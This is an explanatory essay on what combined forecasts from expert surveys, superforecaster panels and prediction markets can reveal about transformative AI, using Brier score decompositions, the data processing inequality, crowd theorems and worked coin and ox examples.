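# What combined forecasts can and cannot tell us about transformative AI

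## Where the information in a combined forecast comes from

A combined forecast summarizes several people's forecasts of the same thing in one number, which can be their mean, their median, or the price at which they trade bets on it. Governments, companies and researchers use such numbers for elections, wars, epidemics and sales, and more recently for artificial intelligence. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* lists several attempts to forecast AI, including a tournament on AI progress on the forecasting site Metaculus and another on risks to humanity's survival. An average of many judgments tends to be more accurate than one person's judgment, but how much more depends on what the people in the crowd know.

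### The emperor's nose and the ox

In 1964 the physicist Richard Feynman joined the commission that recommended mathematics textbooks for California's public schools. He read the books himself, while the other members gave copies to teachers and administrators, collected their ratings and averaged them. The publisher of one three-volume set had missed the deadline for one volume, so it submitted covers with blank pages between them. Feynman had not received that volume and did not rate it, but six of the ten members had a rating for it, which was slightly higher than the ratings for the two finished volumes.

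Feynman (1999), in *Judging Books by Their Covers*, a reprinted chapter of his memoir, compares this to an old problem. Nobody is allowed to see the Emperor of China, and someone wants to know how long his nose is. This person asks people all over the country to guess and averages their answers. The average looks very accurate because there are so many guesses, but nobody has learned anything about the emperor.

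Suppose the guesses scatter around their average by about half a centimetre. If they are independent, the typical error of an average is the scatter divided by the square root of the number of guesses, so a million guesses give an average that looks accurate to about 0.0005 centimetres. But that is the precision with which they estimate the average opinion about the emperor's nose, not its length. The guesses and their average would be the same if the nose were twice as long.

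At a livestock show in Plymouth, visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, with prizes for the closest guesses. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards and found 787 of them usable. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) reported a median guess of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis 2014) used the worksheets to correct the median to 1,208 pounds and the true weight to 1,197. The mean guess was also 1,197 pounds.

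Individual guessers did much worse. A quarter of them guessed 1,162 pounds or less, another quarter guessed 1,236 or more, and only one guessed the exact weight. Wallis quotes a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. By the same square-root rule, the mean of 787 independent, unbiased guesses should miss by around 2 pounds, so we should expect the mean to be very close, though an exact match took a little luck.

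Within weeks, Perry-Coste (1907) argued in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum* that the guesses centred on the right weight because most people who enter such contests are butchers, farmers and others who work with cattle. Such people, Perry-Coste wrote, judge weights for a living, enter often, compare notes and correct themselves. Perry-Coste knew of a butcher's son, not yet thirteen, who was already among the best judges in the district. Galton replied that some 800 competitors were too many to be mostly experts and that the wildest guesses were too far off to come from experts, but conceded that he had no facts to test this. The cards did not ask for an occupation. The dispute does not matter here because the competitors, expert or not, could look at the ox, and a heavier ox would have drawn heavier guesses.

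### Signals, priors and noise

The nose-guessers lacked that last property. A signal is anything a forecaster has observed that is statistically related to the answer, as the sight of an ox is related to its weight. A prior is the probability or estimate that a person holds before seeing any signal about the case at hand. Someone who knows only that the emperor is an adult man will sensibly guess the length of an ordinary man's nose, but that guess rests on general knowledge of noses, which the person asking the question already had. Noise is scatter in forecasts that is unrelated to the answer, from sources such as a misremembered figure, a mood or a habit of rounding up.

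An informed participant is a forecaster who has a signal about the answer beyond what everyone already knows. An empty pool is a group whose signals, even combined, add nothing to that common knowledge about the answer. Whether a pool is empty depends on both the group and the question. Plymouth's butchers, for example, were well informed about the ox but would have been an empty pool for the question about the nose.

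If even one courtier has seen the emperor, the pool of answers contains some information about his nose, but a plain average would barely reflect it. Suppose the courtier knows that the nose is two centimetres longer than people think. Adding this one answer to a million others moves the average by only two millionths of a centimetre. A combined forecast can therefore be poor because nobody knew the answer, or because somebody knew and the method of combining gave their answer too little weight. Better methods can fix only the second problem.

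### Keeping score

Judging whether a forecast has improved requires a measure of accuracy, usually the Brier score for yes-or-no questions. This score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game as an example. In each of many rounds, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters state the probability of two heads. Two heads come up a quarter of the time. A forecaster who sees neither toss and always says 25% scores 0.75² = 0.5625 in a quarter of the rounds and 0.25² = 0.0625 in the rest, for an average of 0.1875. The same arithmetic gives the scores of forecasters who see or believe other things.

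| What the forecaster goes by | Stated chance of two heads | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The known odds only | always 25% | 0.1875 |
| A false belief that the coin lands heads 60% of the time | always 36% | 0.1996 |
| The real first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| An unrelated toss that the forecaster takes for the first | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |
| The real first toss, plus an unrelated toss that the forecaster takes for the second | 0% or 100% | 0.25 |

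The first toss is a signal, and it cuts the score from 0.1875 to 0.125. The false belief about the coin is what Satopää and colleagues call bias, an error in the same direction every time. The unrelated toss is noise, and it worsens the score more than the bias does. The forecaster in the last row has a real signal but still scores worse than someone who has seen nothing, because the noise outweighs the signal.

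Suppose a crowd replaces each of the last two forecasters, and every member watches a different unrelated toss. In the crowd that sees only unrelated tosses, about half say 0% and half say 50%, so the average is 25% in every round and scores 0.1875. In the other crowd, everybody says 0% when the real first toss is tails. When it is heads, half say 100% and half say 0%, for an average of 50%. Across all rounds, this crowd's average scores 0.125. Members of both crowds score 0.25 on their own, so averaging helps both. The first crowd's average only matches the prior, which one sensible person could have given at the start. Adding members would not improve it, and this limit holds well beyond coins. The second crowd does better than the prior because its members saw the real first toss.

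Brier, who invented the score, worked through ten real forecasts of rain in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecaster scored 0.095. (Brier's own version counts rain and no-rain separately, so his figures are twice as large.) A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another would have done best by saying 30% every time, for a score of 0.21. Brier advised people without skill, like the first crowd, to state only the long-run frequency.

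Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* splits a forecaster's score, where lower is better, into three parts. The first is the difficulty of the questions, which depends only on how often the events happen. The score then rises if the stated probabilities do not match the observed frequencies, and falls if the forecaster sorts the likelier cases from the less likely. In an example with 64 forecasts and 30 successes, difficulty contributes 0.249, mismatched probabilities add 0.012 and sorting subtracts 0.061, for a score of about 0.20. Someone who said 47% all 64 times would score 0.249, because identical forecasts do not sort the cases. A closely related measure is discrimination, which is how far forecasts differ between events that happen and events that do not. Discrimination requires information, because a forecaster can sort cases reliably only by knowing something about them.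 A forecaster can correct mismatched probabilities without that knowledge, by learning to be less sure of everything.

### Three ways of combining forecasts

After Feynman left the commission, he objected to a science textbook at one of its public meetings. His successor answered that sixty-five engineers at an aircraft company had approved it. *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985) gives his reply, which was that the company should have worked out who its better engineers were and had them look at the book. The three methods that people most often apply to AI can each be read as a way of finding the people who know most about the question and giving their answers more weight.

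An expert survey selects people by profession. The organisers send a questionnaire to, for example, everyone who has published at certain conferences, and ask for the probability of some event by a given year, or for the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Respondents usually answer once and alone, and they seldom gain anything by being right. The organisers then report a median or a mean, perhaps with the spread around it. A person who has studied the question for ten years normally counts the same as one who first considered it on opening the questionnaire, and people who do not reply are left out of the average. Feynman noticed the same problem with the blank book, which fewer members than usual had rated, though this could not be seen from the average.

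Superforecaster panels are made up of people with strong forecasting track records, most of whom are not specialists in the subject. The term "superforecaster" comes from four yearly geopolitical tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. In a talk, Satopää (2023) counts more than 20,000 forecasters and over 500 questions, such as whether the UN's count of Syrian refugees would pass 250,000 before April 1, 2013. At the end of each year, one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, gave the title to the most accurate 2% of its forecasters and let them work together the next year. Panel members receive a question with a deadline and a clear rule for settling it, and add whatever they can find in public sources. They argue, revise their estimates and each give a probability, and the organisers usually combine these into a median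 or a weighted average.

In a prediction market, people choose whether to bet and how much, so those with direct knowledge can bet heavily while everyone else stays out. A typical contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the event is 70% likely and sees a price of 55 cents expects to make 15 cents per contract, so they have a reason to buy, and their buying pushes the price up. People read the price as a probability. The incentive to trade works only if the trader will still be able to use the money when the contract pays out.

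*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) compared many ways of combining forecasts from geopolitical tournaments. Simple averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and some more elaborate statistical methods also reduced bias and drew more valid information out of the group. That is an advantage on questions like the number of Syrian refugees, where forecasters can learn from news reports and official counts, but it may not carry over to questions where no such evidence exists.

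### The question for advanced AI

Much of the interest in AI forecasts is in unprecedented events. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which, according to whoever sets it, a danger or a safety duty begins. One example is the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Deceptive alignment is when a model behaves well in training and testing because that serves aims it would pursue differently later. People can define terms like these differently. Sempere cites a fellow forecaster, Misha Yagudin, who knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities). Two people who give the same date may therefore be forecasting different events.

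An expert survey, a superforecaster panel or a prediction market may have no information to pool. A fair test of whether it still adds anything is whether we should expect its forecast to get a better Brier score than one careful person who simply states the prior. This test leaves out a smaller benefit. Careful people are not always available, and averaging many noisy guesses may be an easy way to find out what the prior is.

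For many of the most important questions, we can't test a forecast by waiting to score it. As Sempere points out, some questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, resolve only when it is too late to use the answer. Scores from quiet years can also mislead. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it will take fifty years on average to arrive, and until then people who say 0% will score better than those who say 2%. So for each question, we have to ask what anyone could have observed by now that would have been different if the answer were different.

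## Why combining forecasts cannot add information

If nobody has observed anything that depends on the answer to a question, no method of combining people's forecasts can provide information about that answer. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, which is the mathematical study of how much we can learn about one quantity from another.

### The data processing inequality

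Call the answer to a question T, where T is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Forecasters observe signals S₁, …, Sₙ that are related to T. Each of them turns a signal into a forecast, usually adding some noise, and the organisers turn all the forecasts into one number, the aggregate A. This makes a chain:

T → signals → forecasts → A

The arrows stand for statistical dependence, so T can lie in the future. The argument relies on the assumption that A is related to T only through the signals. Anyone who knew every signal would learn nothing more about T from the forecasts or from A.

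Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and an event with a 25% chance has 0.81 bits, because it is easier to guess. The mutual information between T and another quantity X, written I(T; X), is the number of bits by which learning X reduces our uncertainty about T on average. In full,

I(T; X) = Σ p(t, x) log₂ [p(t, x) / (p(t) p(x))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Each logarithm compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if T and X were unrelated. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a set of lecture notes, has proofs that mutual information is never negative and that it is zero only when the two quantities are independent.

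The data processing inequality is then

I(T; A) ≤ I(T; S₁, …, Sₙ).

Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of an information theory course at Duke University, proves it in a few lines. Write S for all the signals together. We can count the information about T in S and A in two ways, starting with either one:

I(T; S, A) = I(T; S) + I(T; A | S)

I(T; S, A) = I(T; A) + I(T; S | A)

The vertical bar means "given that we already know". I(T; A | S) is zero because A adds nothing about T once we know the signals. I(T; S | A) cannot be negative, so I(T; A) is at most I(T; S). Xie summarizes this as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". In an empty pool, the signals contain no information about T beyond common knowledge, so A contains none either, whether it is a mean, a median, a market price or the output of an elaborate algorithm.

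The coin game from the last section shows this limit. Forecasters state the probability that two fair tosses both come up heads, which has 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Seeing the first toss provides 0.31 bits of information about the result. If a forecaster sees it but also mistakes an unrelated toss for the second one, their forecast contains only 0.07 bits. Averaging the forecasts of a large crowd of such people brings the information back to 0.31 bits, because it removes the noise that obscured the first toss in each forecast. The average cannot exceed 0.31 bits unless somebody sees the second toss. Extremizing, which moves an average away from 50%, would not help either, because a reversible change to a number does not change its mutual information with T.

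There are two ways around the limit. First, organisers can add information of their own. Satopää and colleagues distinguish methods that need only the current forecasts from methods that learn weights and corrections from the outcomes of earlier questions. We should count those outcomes as one more signal on the right-hand side. Second, a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, as when a published warning about a bank starts a run on it. A is then one of the causes of T, and the chain above no longer applies.

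Readers who know less than the crowd can still learn from it. Someone who had only met children would learn from the nose-guessers roughly how long an adult's nose is. Similarly, an official new to AI can learn from a survey what people in the field take for granted, even if the respondents have no signal about the answer. Such readers learn the prior, which a textbook or one well-read colleague might have supplied just as well.

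### Better scores without information

In the coin game, averaging improved the score from 0.25 to 0.1875 for a crowd that saw only unrelated tosses. People who guess at random gain even more. Suppose each person picks a probability p at random, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the event happens, the expected Brier score is the average of (1 − p)² over all values of p, which is 1/3. If it doesn't happen, the average of p² is also 1/3. The average of many such forecasts is about 50%, which scores about 1/4 in either case.

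The average of n random guesses has an expected score of 1/4 + 1/(12n), which is about 0.258 for ten people. One person who said 50% every time would score 0.25, which is slightly better.

The gain from 1/3 to 1/4, about 0.083, is larger than the gain from averaging real forecasters. In the geopolitical tournaments, Satopää and colleagues estimate that, a month before the questions resolved, averaging improved untrained people's scores by about 0.05. Reducing noise improved the scores by 0.07, but averaging also added bias and lost some information, which worsened them by 0.02. Going from small crowds to crowds of 75 improved these averages only a little. The tournament forecasters, unlike the random guessers, did know things, but nobody could tell that from the size of the improvement.

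### Errors that people share

Noise cancels only to the extent that people make different errors. Suppose that each person's error has variance σ² and that the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of the average's error is then

σ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n,

which is what we would get from n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. At r = 0.5, a hundred people are worth 1.98 independent ones, and no crowd, however large, is worth more than two. At r = 0.1, a hundred people are worth about nine, and a million are worth about ten.

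People can make the same error without talking to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks a group of economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and forbids them to communicate. The advisers all read the same published evidence. If it makes the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable advisers will make the same mistake. A theoretical assumption they all learned, or weather that gives them all a headache, would have the same effect.

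The standard error that organisers usually report does not reflect this. They calculate it from how far the forecasts differ from one another, because they do not yet know how far the forecasts are from the truth. Suppose people forecast the year of some event, with a typical individual error of 10 years and r = 0.5. Their forecasts will scatter by about 7 years around their average, so with a hundred respondents the reported standard error is 0.7 years. The real typical error of the average is 7.1 years. With ten thousand respondents, the reported figure falls to 0.07 years, but the real error is still 7.1 years.

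A bias that all respondents share is even worse. If they all put the event five years too late, the average is also five years too late, and the forecasts are spread exactly as widely as they would be without the bias.

### What the crowd theorems require

People often cite two theorems as reasons to trust crowds. The Marquis de Condorcet published the first, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785. It applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, where each member independently has the same probability p of voting for the right one. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of 100,000 voters with p = 0.51, whose majority is right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. The majority is no better than a coin toss at p = 0.5, whatever the size of the group, and with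 the same 100,000 voters it is almost certain to be wrong at p = 0.49.

The condition on p is stricter than it looks, because p has to exceed one half whichever answer is true. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening and nobody knows anything else about it. Everyone votes no, and everyone is right 90% of the time. The majority is also right 90% of the time, and adding voters doesn't help, because on the occasions when the event does happen p is zero. For the theorem to apply, people must be more likely to vote yes when yes is the right answer, which means that they must have a signal. (Voters with p = 0.49 have one too, in a sense. A reader who knew that they leaned the wrong way could bet against the majority, but would need a record of settled questions to find that out.)

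The other difficulty is that advisers' errors may not be independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a case where a government asks its advisers questions, half of them easy and half hard. Each adviser is right 99% of the time on easy questions and 49% of the time on hard ones, or 74% overall. The majority of a very large group is right on almost every easy question and wrong on almost every hard one, or right about 50% of the time overall, so the government would do better to ask one adviser.

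They replace Condorcet's theorem with one in which questions are more often easy than hard. Larger groups then do better, but their accuracy approaches only the share of questions that are easy, plus half the share on which each person has exactly a 50% chance of being right. If 80% of questions are easy and the rest are hard, a huge group is right 80% of the time. In a later review, *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that independence and competence are in fundamental tension. For example, the votes of the 2007 advisers are independent only once we take their shared evidence as given, and given that evidence, which was misleading, the advisers are not competent.

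The other theorem is the diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page made popular. It relates three quantities:

(error of the mean)² = average squared error of the individuals − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean. Suppose the true value is 10 and three people guess 8, 12 and 16. Their mean is 12, which has a squared error of 4. The individual squared errors average 14.67 and the diversity is 10.67, and the difference is 4, as it should be.

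This is algebra, so it holds for any numbers, including random ones. The squared error of the mean can therefore never be larger than the average squared error of the individuals. But a more diverse crowd is not necessarily more accurate. If the three people guess 4, 12 and 20 instead, the diversity is four times as large, at 42.67, but the average squared error of the individuals has grown by the same amount as the diversity. The mean is still 12, so its error is unchanged. In *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, Nobre and Fontanari (2020) make the general point that diversity and individual error do not vary independently, so an increase in diversity can raise, lower or not change the crowd's error.

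### Fifty years of economic forecasts

*Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) tested these ideas on the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Every quarter since 1968, a few dozen economists have forecast measures such as US output for the current quarter and the next four. Across 8,650 of these forecasting rounds, the mean forecast was closer to the truth than every individual forecast in 1.7% of rounds, and closer than most individual forecasts in 66.8%.

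For comparison, Reia and Fontanari simulated crowds with the same sizes and scatter, but with guesses centred on the true value. Those crowds beat every member in 16.3% of rounds and most members in 99.8%. In one real round, 85% of the 39 economists did better than the group's mean forecast. The diversity theorem still held because four of the economists had given wildly wrong forecasts, which greatly raised the average individual error.

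When the economists' forecasts of nominal GDP were more diverse, the mean forecast tended to have a larger error. The rank correlations between diversity and error were 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for a year ahead. We should expect this if people disagree more about harder questions, and the simulated crowds showed the same pattern.

In 85% of rounds, the mean forecast missed the truth by more than could plausibly happen if the forecasters were independent and unbiased (at the usual 5% level). Reia and Fontanari conclude that the economists were biased. Their test cannot distinguish a lasting bias from a surprise that affected everyone at once, such as an unexpected recession. In both cases, though, the economists shared the error, so a larger panel would not have removed it.

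A follow-up paper, *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022), covers 15,455 rounds and 20 measures. The mean forecast was off by 20% on average, only about two percentage points better than an economist picked at random (22%), while the most accurate economist in each round was off by 15%. A few very bad rounds raised these averages a lot, since the mean forecast's error was below 5% in 58% of rounds.

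The median did about as well as the mean. In every round it was at least as close to the truth as half of the economists, but this is true of the median of any set of guesses, including guesses about the emperor's nose. If the truth lies above the median, everyone who guessed below the median is further from the truth, and the same holds the other way round.

### Separating information from noise

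We need a measure that improves only when forecasts are related to the answer. The meteorologist Allan Murphy provided one in 1973, when he split the Brier score into three terms. Kolassa's example in the last section used this split, and here are the formulas. Put together all the occasions on which a forecaster stated the same probability P_k. Let n_k be the number of these occasions, f_k the share of them on which the event happened, N the number of all forecasts, and f the share of events that happened overall. Then

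Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

reliability = Σ (n_k / N) (P_k − f_k)²,

resolution = Σ (n_k / N) (f_k − f)²,

uncertainty = f (1 − f).

The name of the first term is confusing because a reliable forecaster has a reliability term of zero. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to read the formulas, using a corrected forecast that replaces each stated probability with how often the event happened when that probability was stated. The reliability term is how much this correction improves the score. Resolution is how much better the corrected forecast scores than one that always states the overall frequency.

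Resolution is zero exactly when events are equally frequent after every stated probability. The forecast then contains no information about the outcome. Mutual information and discrimination are zero in the same cases. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that a better-informed forecaster has higher resolution on every proper score, including the Brier score. A proper score is one on which people do best by stating what they really believe. Zhu and Ebert, two weather forecasting researchers, add that no statistical correction of the forecasts can improve resolution.

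The random guessers from earlier have a reliability term of 1/12, a resolution of zero and an uncertainty of 1/4, which add up to 1/3. Averaging removes the 1/12 and leaves the resolution at zero. The same calculation for the coin game, where uncertainty is always 0.1875, gives the following.

| Forecast | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score | Information in bits |
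|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person who sees only an unrelated toss | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average of many such people | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| One person who sees the real first toss and an unrelated one | 0.0833 | 0.0208 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Average of many such people | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.31 |

The two individuals have the same Brier score, although one of them knows something and the other does not. Their resolution tells them apart.

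With few questions, though, measured resolution is too high. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2012) shows that the usual calculation overestimates how well a forecaster would score after correction. In the extreme case, when no probability occurs twice, every f_k is 0 or 1, and even random numbers seem to have perfect resolution. Sorting forecasts into ranges reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If we sort random forecasts on 30 questions into ten ranges, and half the questions resolve yes, we should expect a measured resolution of about 0.075 from luck alone.

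### Tests on settled questions

A simple way to test whether a crowd's forecast contains information is to compare it with forecasts that require no special knowledge. The easiest to beat is a constant, such as the long-run frequency of the event. A no-change forecast repeats the latest value. A trend forecast extends the recent past in a straight line or with a standard statistical model.

The choice of baseline matters a lot. Siegert scored a climate model's forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a score related to the Brier score but measured in degrees. Against a constant forecast, their resolution was 0.079 degrees. But summers were getting warmer over this period, and against a simple forecast based on the previous summer, the resolution was only 0.043 degrees. Nearly half of the model's apparent information was already in the previous summer's temperature.

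This is likely to be a common problem with questions about AI, since many measures of AI progress have risen for years. A crowd that knows only about this trend will beat both a constant forecast and a no-change forecast. In at least one forecasting tournament, simple rules did as well as the individual forecasters.

The professional economists pass a test of this kind. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari compared them with ARIMA, a standard model that predicts a series from its own past values. ARIMA was off by 31% on average and was more accurate than the crowd in 28% of rounds. It was not a strong benchmark, because it had only the last twelve quarterly values to learn from, while the economists could follow the news and had already seen part of the quarter when they made their shortest forecasts. The economists' forecasts were better because they had information that was not in the recent figures.

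Passing such a test shows that a crowd had information about the questions in the test, but not that the same people know anything about a different kind of question. A crowd may fail because it knows nothing or because noise outweighs what it knows, as with the person in the coin game who saw the real first toss and still scored 0.25. If there are enough settled questions, we can tell which it is by checking the resolution.

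### Tests on open questions

We can't score forecasts on a question that hasn't resolved, so we can only test them indirectly. One way is to randomly split a group in half, give each half a different but equivalent wording of the question, and compare the answers. If one half has a median of 10% and the other a median of 40%, at least one median is 15 or more percentage points away from whatever probability the evidence supports.

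A large gap between answers to differently worded questions shows that the wording is driving the answers, but the group may still have information. Reia and Fontanari describe people guessing the number of candies in a jar. When one group hears the number 400 mentioned in passing and another hears 800, their average guesses are far apart, although everyone can see the jar. Stable answers prove even less. People would probably give about the same length for the emperor's nose however we phrased the question, because they would all be thinking of an ordinary nose.

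Another test is how forecasts respond to evidence. Informed forecasters should change their minds when they learn something that would have been different if the answer were different, and should hardly react to irrelevant news. Organisers can show a new result to a random half of the group, or compare forecasts before and after an event. If people react just as strongly to irrelevant news, much of the movement in their forecasts is noise. If they don't react to an important result, they may have missed it or already allowed for it. Even sensible-looking reactions show only what people believe the evidence means, since the people guessing about the emperor's nose would also revise their answers after a rumour about his face, whether or not the person who started it had ever seen him.

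Organisers can also check whether people who know more about the subject give different forecasts, by asking everyone factual questions with known answers and seeing whether the scores correlate with the forecasts. Reia and Fontanari mention the example of asking everyone in France for India's gross domestic product. Most people would have no idea, but those who had studied India's economy would presumably give answers that were closer together and different from everyone else's. If a large group shows no such difference, knowledge of the subject probably has little bearing on the answer, or everyone already has it. In either case, a panel of experts would add little to the prior.

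Any difference could come from real signals, but there are other possible explanations. Experts may have learned the same mistaken theory from the same teachers, like the advisers in 2007. People may also have chosen their field because of what they already believed, so the people who study a danger most closely may be the ones who were most worried about it to begin with. To rule out these explanations, we would need to check whether the more knowledgeable people were also closer to the truth on related questions that have since resolved.

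## How a group can know more than any of its members

The data processing inequality limits a combined forecast to the information in all the members' signals taken together. Within that limit, a group can know far more than its best-informed member. It can even know the answer to a question that no single member knows anything about.

### Five tosses of one coin

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket that contains a fair coin and a coin with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random, and forecasters state the probability that it is the two-headed one. Before any toss, this is 50%. A forecaster then sees the coin land heads. The two-headed coin always lands heads and the fair coin does so half the time, so this result is twice as likely if the coin is two-headed as if it is fair. Multiplying the prior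 odds of 1 to 1 by this likelihood ratio of 2 gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%.

Suppose that five forecasters each see heads and each say 67%. If they all watched the same toss, they share one piece of evidence and 67% is right. If they watched five different tosses, the ratios multiply to 2⁵ = 32, and the right probability is 32/33, or about 97%. The average is 67% in both cases. Nobody can tell from the forecasts alone which answer is right, because that depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

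The loss from averaging is large here. Over many rounds with five separate tosses, one forecaster would have a Brier score of 0.167, the average of all five would score 0.122, and someone who saw every toss would score 0.015. But the average still contains all the information, since we can work out the number of heads from it. A forecaster who sees tails knows the coin is fair and says 0%, so an average of 67% means five heads, 53% means four, and so on. A reader who knew the set-up could replace 67% with 97% and anything lower with 0%. The whole gap between 0.122 and 0.015 is therefore in the reliability term, and closing it does not break the inequality. One toss provides 0.31 bits about the coin and five provide 0.90.

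### Extremizing

Averaging works well when forecasters all try to estimate the same correct probability and miss it by random amounts. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar propose a different model of disagreement, the partial information framework, in which each forecaster has part of the relevant information and states the probability that this part supports. Forecasters then disagree only because they know or use different information. For example, two people may hear the same campaign speech, but one pays attention to the content and the other to the audience.

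The ideal combined forecast is the probability someone would give if they had all the forecasters' information. Organisers usually see only the forecasts, so a more realistic aim is the best probability anyone could work out from them. An aggregate that achieves this is called efficient.

To get a formula, the three researchers treat the evidence as a large number of small pieces, some for the event and some against. The event happens if the total is positive, which has a prior probability of 50%. Each of N forecasters sees a share δ of the evidence, and any two of them have a share λ of what they see in common. The efficient aggregate converts each forecast to a probit, which is the point on a standard normal curve with that much probability below it (0 for 50%, about 0.43 for 67%). It then averages the probits, multiplies the result by

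α = γ √(1 − δ) / √(1 − δγ), where γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ),

and converts it back to a probability. The formula for γ is the one that gave the number of effectively independent people in the last section, with overlap in place of correlated errors.

Suppose that five people say 67% and each has seen a tenth of the evidence. If they all saw the same tenth, α is 1 and the answer stays at 67%. If half of what they saw overlaps, α is 1.73 and the answer is 77%. With no overlap, α is 6.7 and the answer is 99.8%. (The basket gave 97% because a few coin tosses are a different kind of evidence from many small pieces.)

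In practice, nobody knows δ or λ, so the researchers estimate them from the forecasts themselves. They reason that well-informed people give forecasts further from 50% and that people with the same information give similar forecasts. These estimates can be wrong. For example, if five people watched five different tosses and all said 67%, they would look as if they had watched the same one.

Satopää and colleagues tested the formula on forecasts by 44 superforecasters who answered 123 geopolitical questions. The plain average scored 0.132 and the formula scored 0.123 (lower is better), while always stating the overall frequency would have scored 0.152. Reliability improved by 0.006 and resolution by 0.004, so more than half of the modest gain came from stating the same information better. They add that superforecasters' averages often need little or no extremizing, because superforecasters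 work together and already share most of what they know.

### Why the answer can lie outside the range

In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää describes two doctors, one who sees only a patient's scan and one who sees only a blood test. Neither finds anything wrong, and each gives a 90% probability that the patient is healthy. Someone who had seen both clear results would give a probability above 90%, but the mean, the median and any other average of the two forecasts is exactly 90%.

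Satopää proved that an aggregate cannot be efficient if it equals the common forecast when people agree and lies strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when they disagree. This holds when the forecasters use their information correctly, sometimes disagree, and can each distinguish only a finite number of cases.

The proof starts with the combination of signals for which the efficient aggregate is lowest. Each forecaster sees only part of this combination, so their forecast is the average of the efficient aggregate over every combination they cannot rule out. That average cannot be below the lowest value, so no forecast is below the aggregate. If the forecasters disagree, the aggregate cannot be strictly above the lowest forecast. If they agree, the aggregate must equal their common forecast, which is possible only if it has the same lowest value in every combination that any of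 them considers possible. We can then set those combinations aside and repeat the argument with the next lowest value. Eventually we either find a disagreement that breaks the rule or run out of combinations, in which case the forecasters never disagreed.

The result does not cover aggregates that may equal the lowest or highest forecast. Suppose one person knows only whether a die landed on 1, another knows only whether it landed on 6, and both forecast whether the number is even. If it landed on 1, they say 0% and 40%, and the right answer given their combined knowledge is 0%. If it landed on 6, they say 60% and 100%, and the right answer is 100%. Otherwise they say 60% and 40%, and the right answer is 50%. The right answer is always within the range of their forecasts, but it sometimes equals the lowest or highest one.

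Averaging gives too little weight to information that only some people have. Suppose two experts estimate a quantity. They share one fact, and each also knows one private fact. All three facts are independent and equally important, and each shifts the estimate up or down from the prior. The ideal estimate adds up all three shifts, but averaging the two experts' estimates counts the shared fact in full and each private fact at only half its weight. Someone who sees only the two estimates does best to add two-thirds of each expert's shift. This counts the shared fact at four-thirds of its weight, which is too much, but it raises the private facts from half to two-thirds. This also explains why averaging worked so well for the ox, since everybody in Plymouth was looking at the same animal.

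### Extremizing an empty pool

Forecasts should be extremized away from the prior, but forecasters usually extremize away from 50%. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 10% and five people each have an independent signal with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each of them says 18%, but their combined evidence implies 78%. Moving 18% away from 50% would lower it when it should rise. Satopää and colleagues, in their comparison of ways to combine forecasts, cite several researchers who argue that nobody can merge dispersed information without knowing the forecasters' priors. The geopolitical tournaments did not routinely ask for these priors.

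If nobody has a signal, extremizing only makes the forecast more confident. Suppose five people say 67% because they have read the same unfounded article, and events of this kind happen half the time. Their average has an expected Brier score of 0.278, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. If an organiser treats the forecasts as five separate signals and publishes 97%, the expected score worsens to 0.471. Extremizing can also hurt a crowd that correctly states the prior. In the earlier coin game, pushing the correct prior of 25% to 10% would worsen the score from 0.1875 to 0.21.

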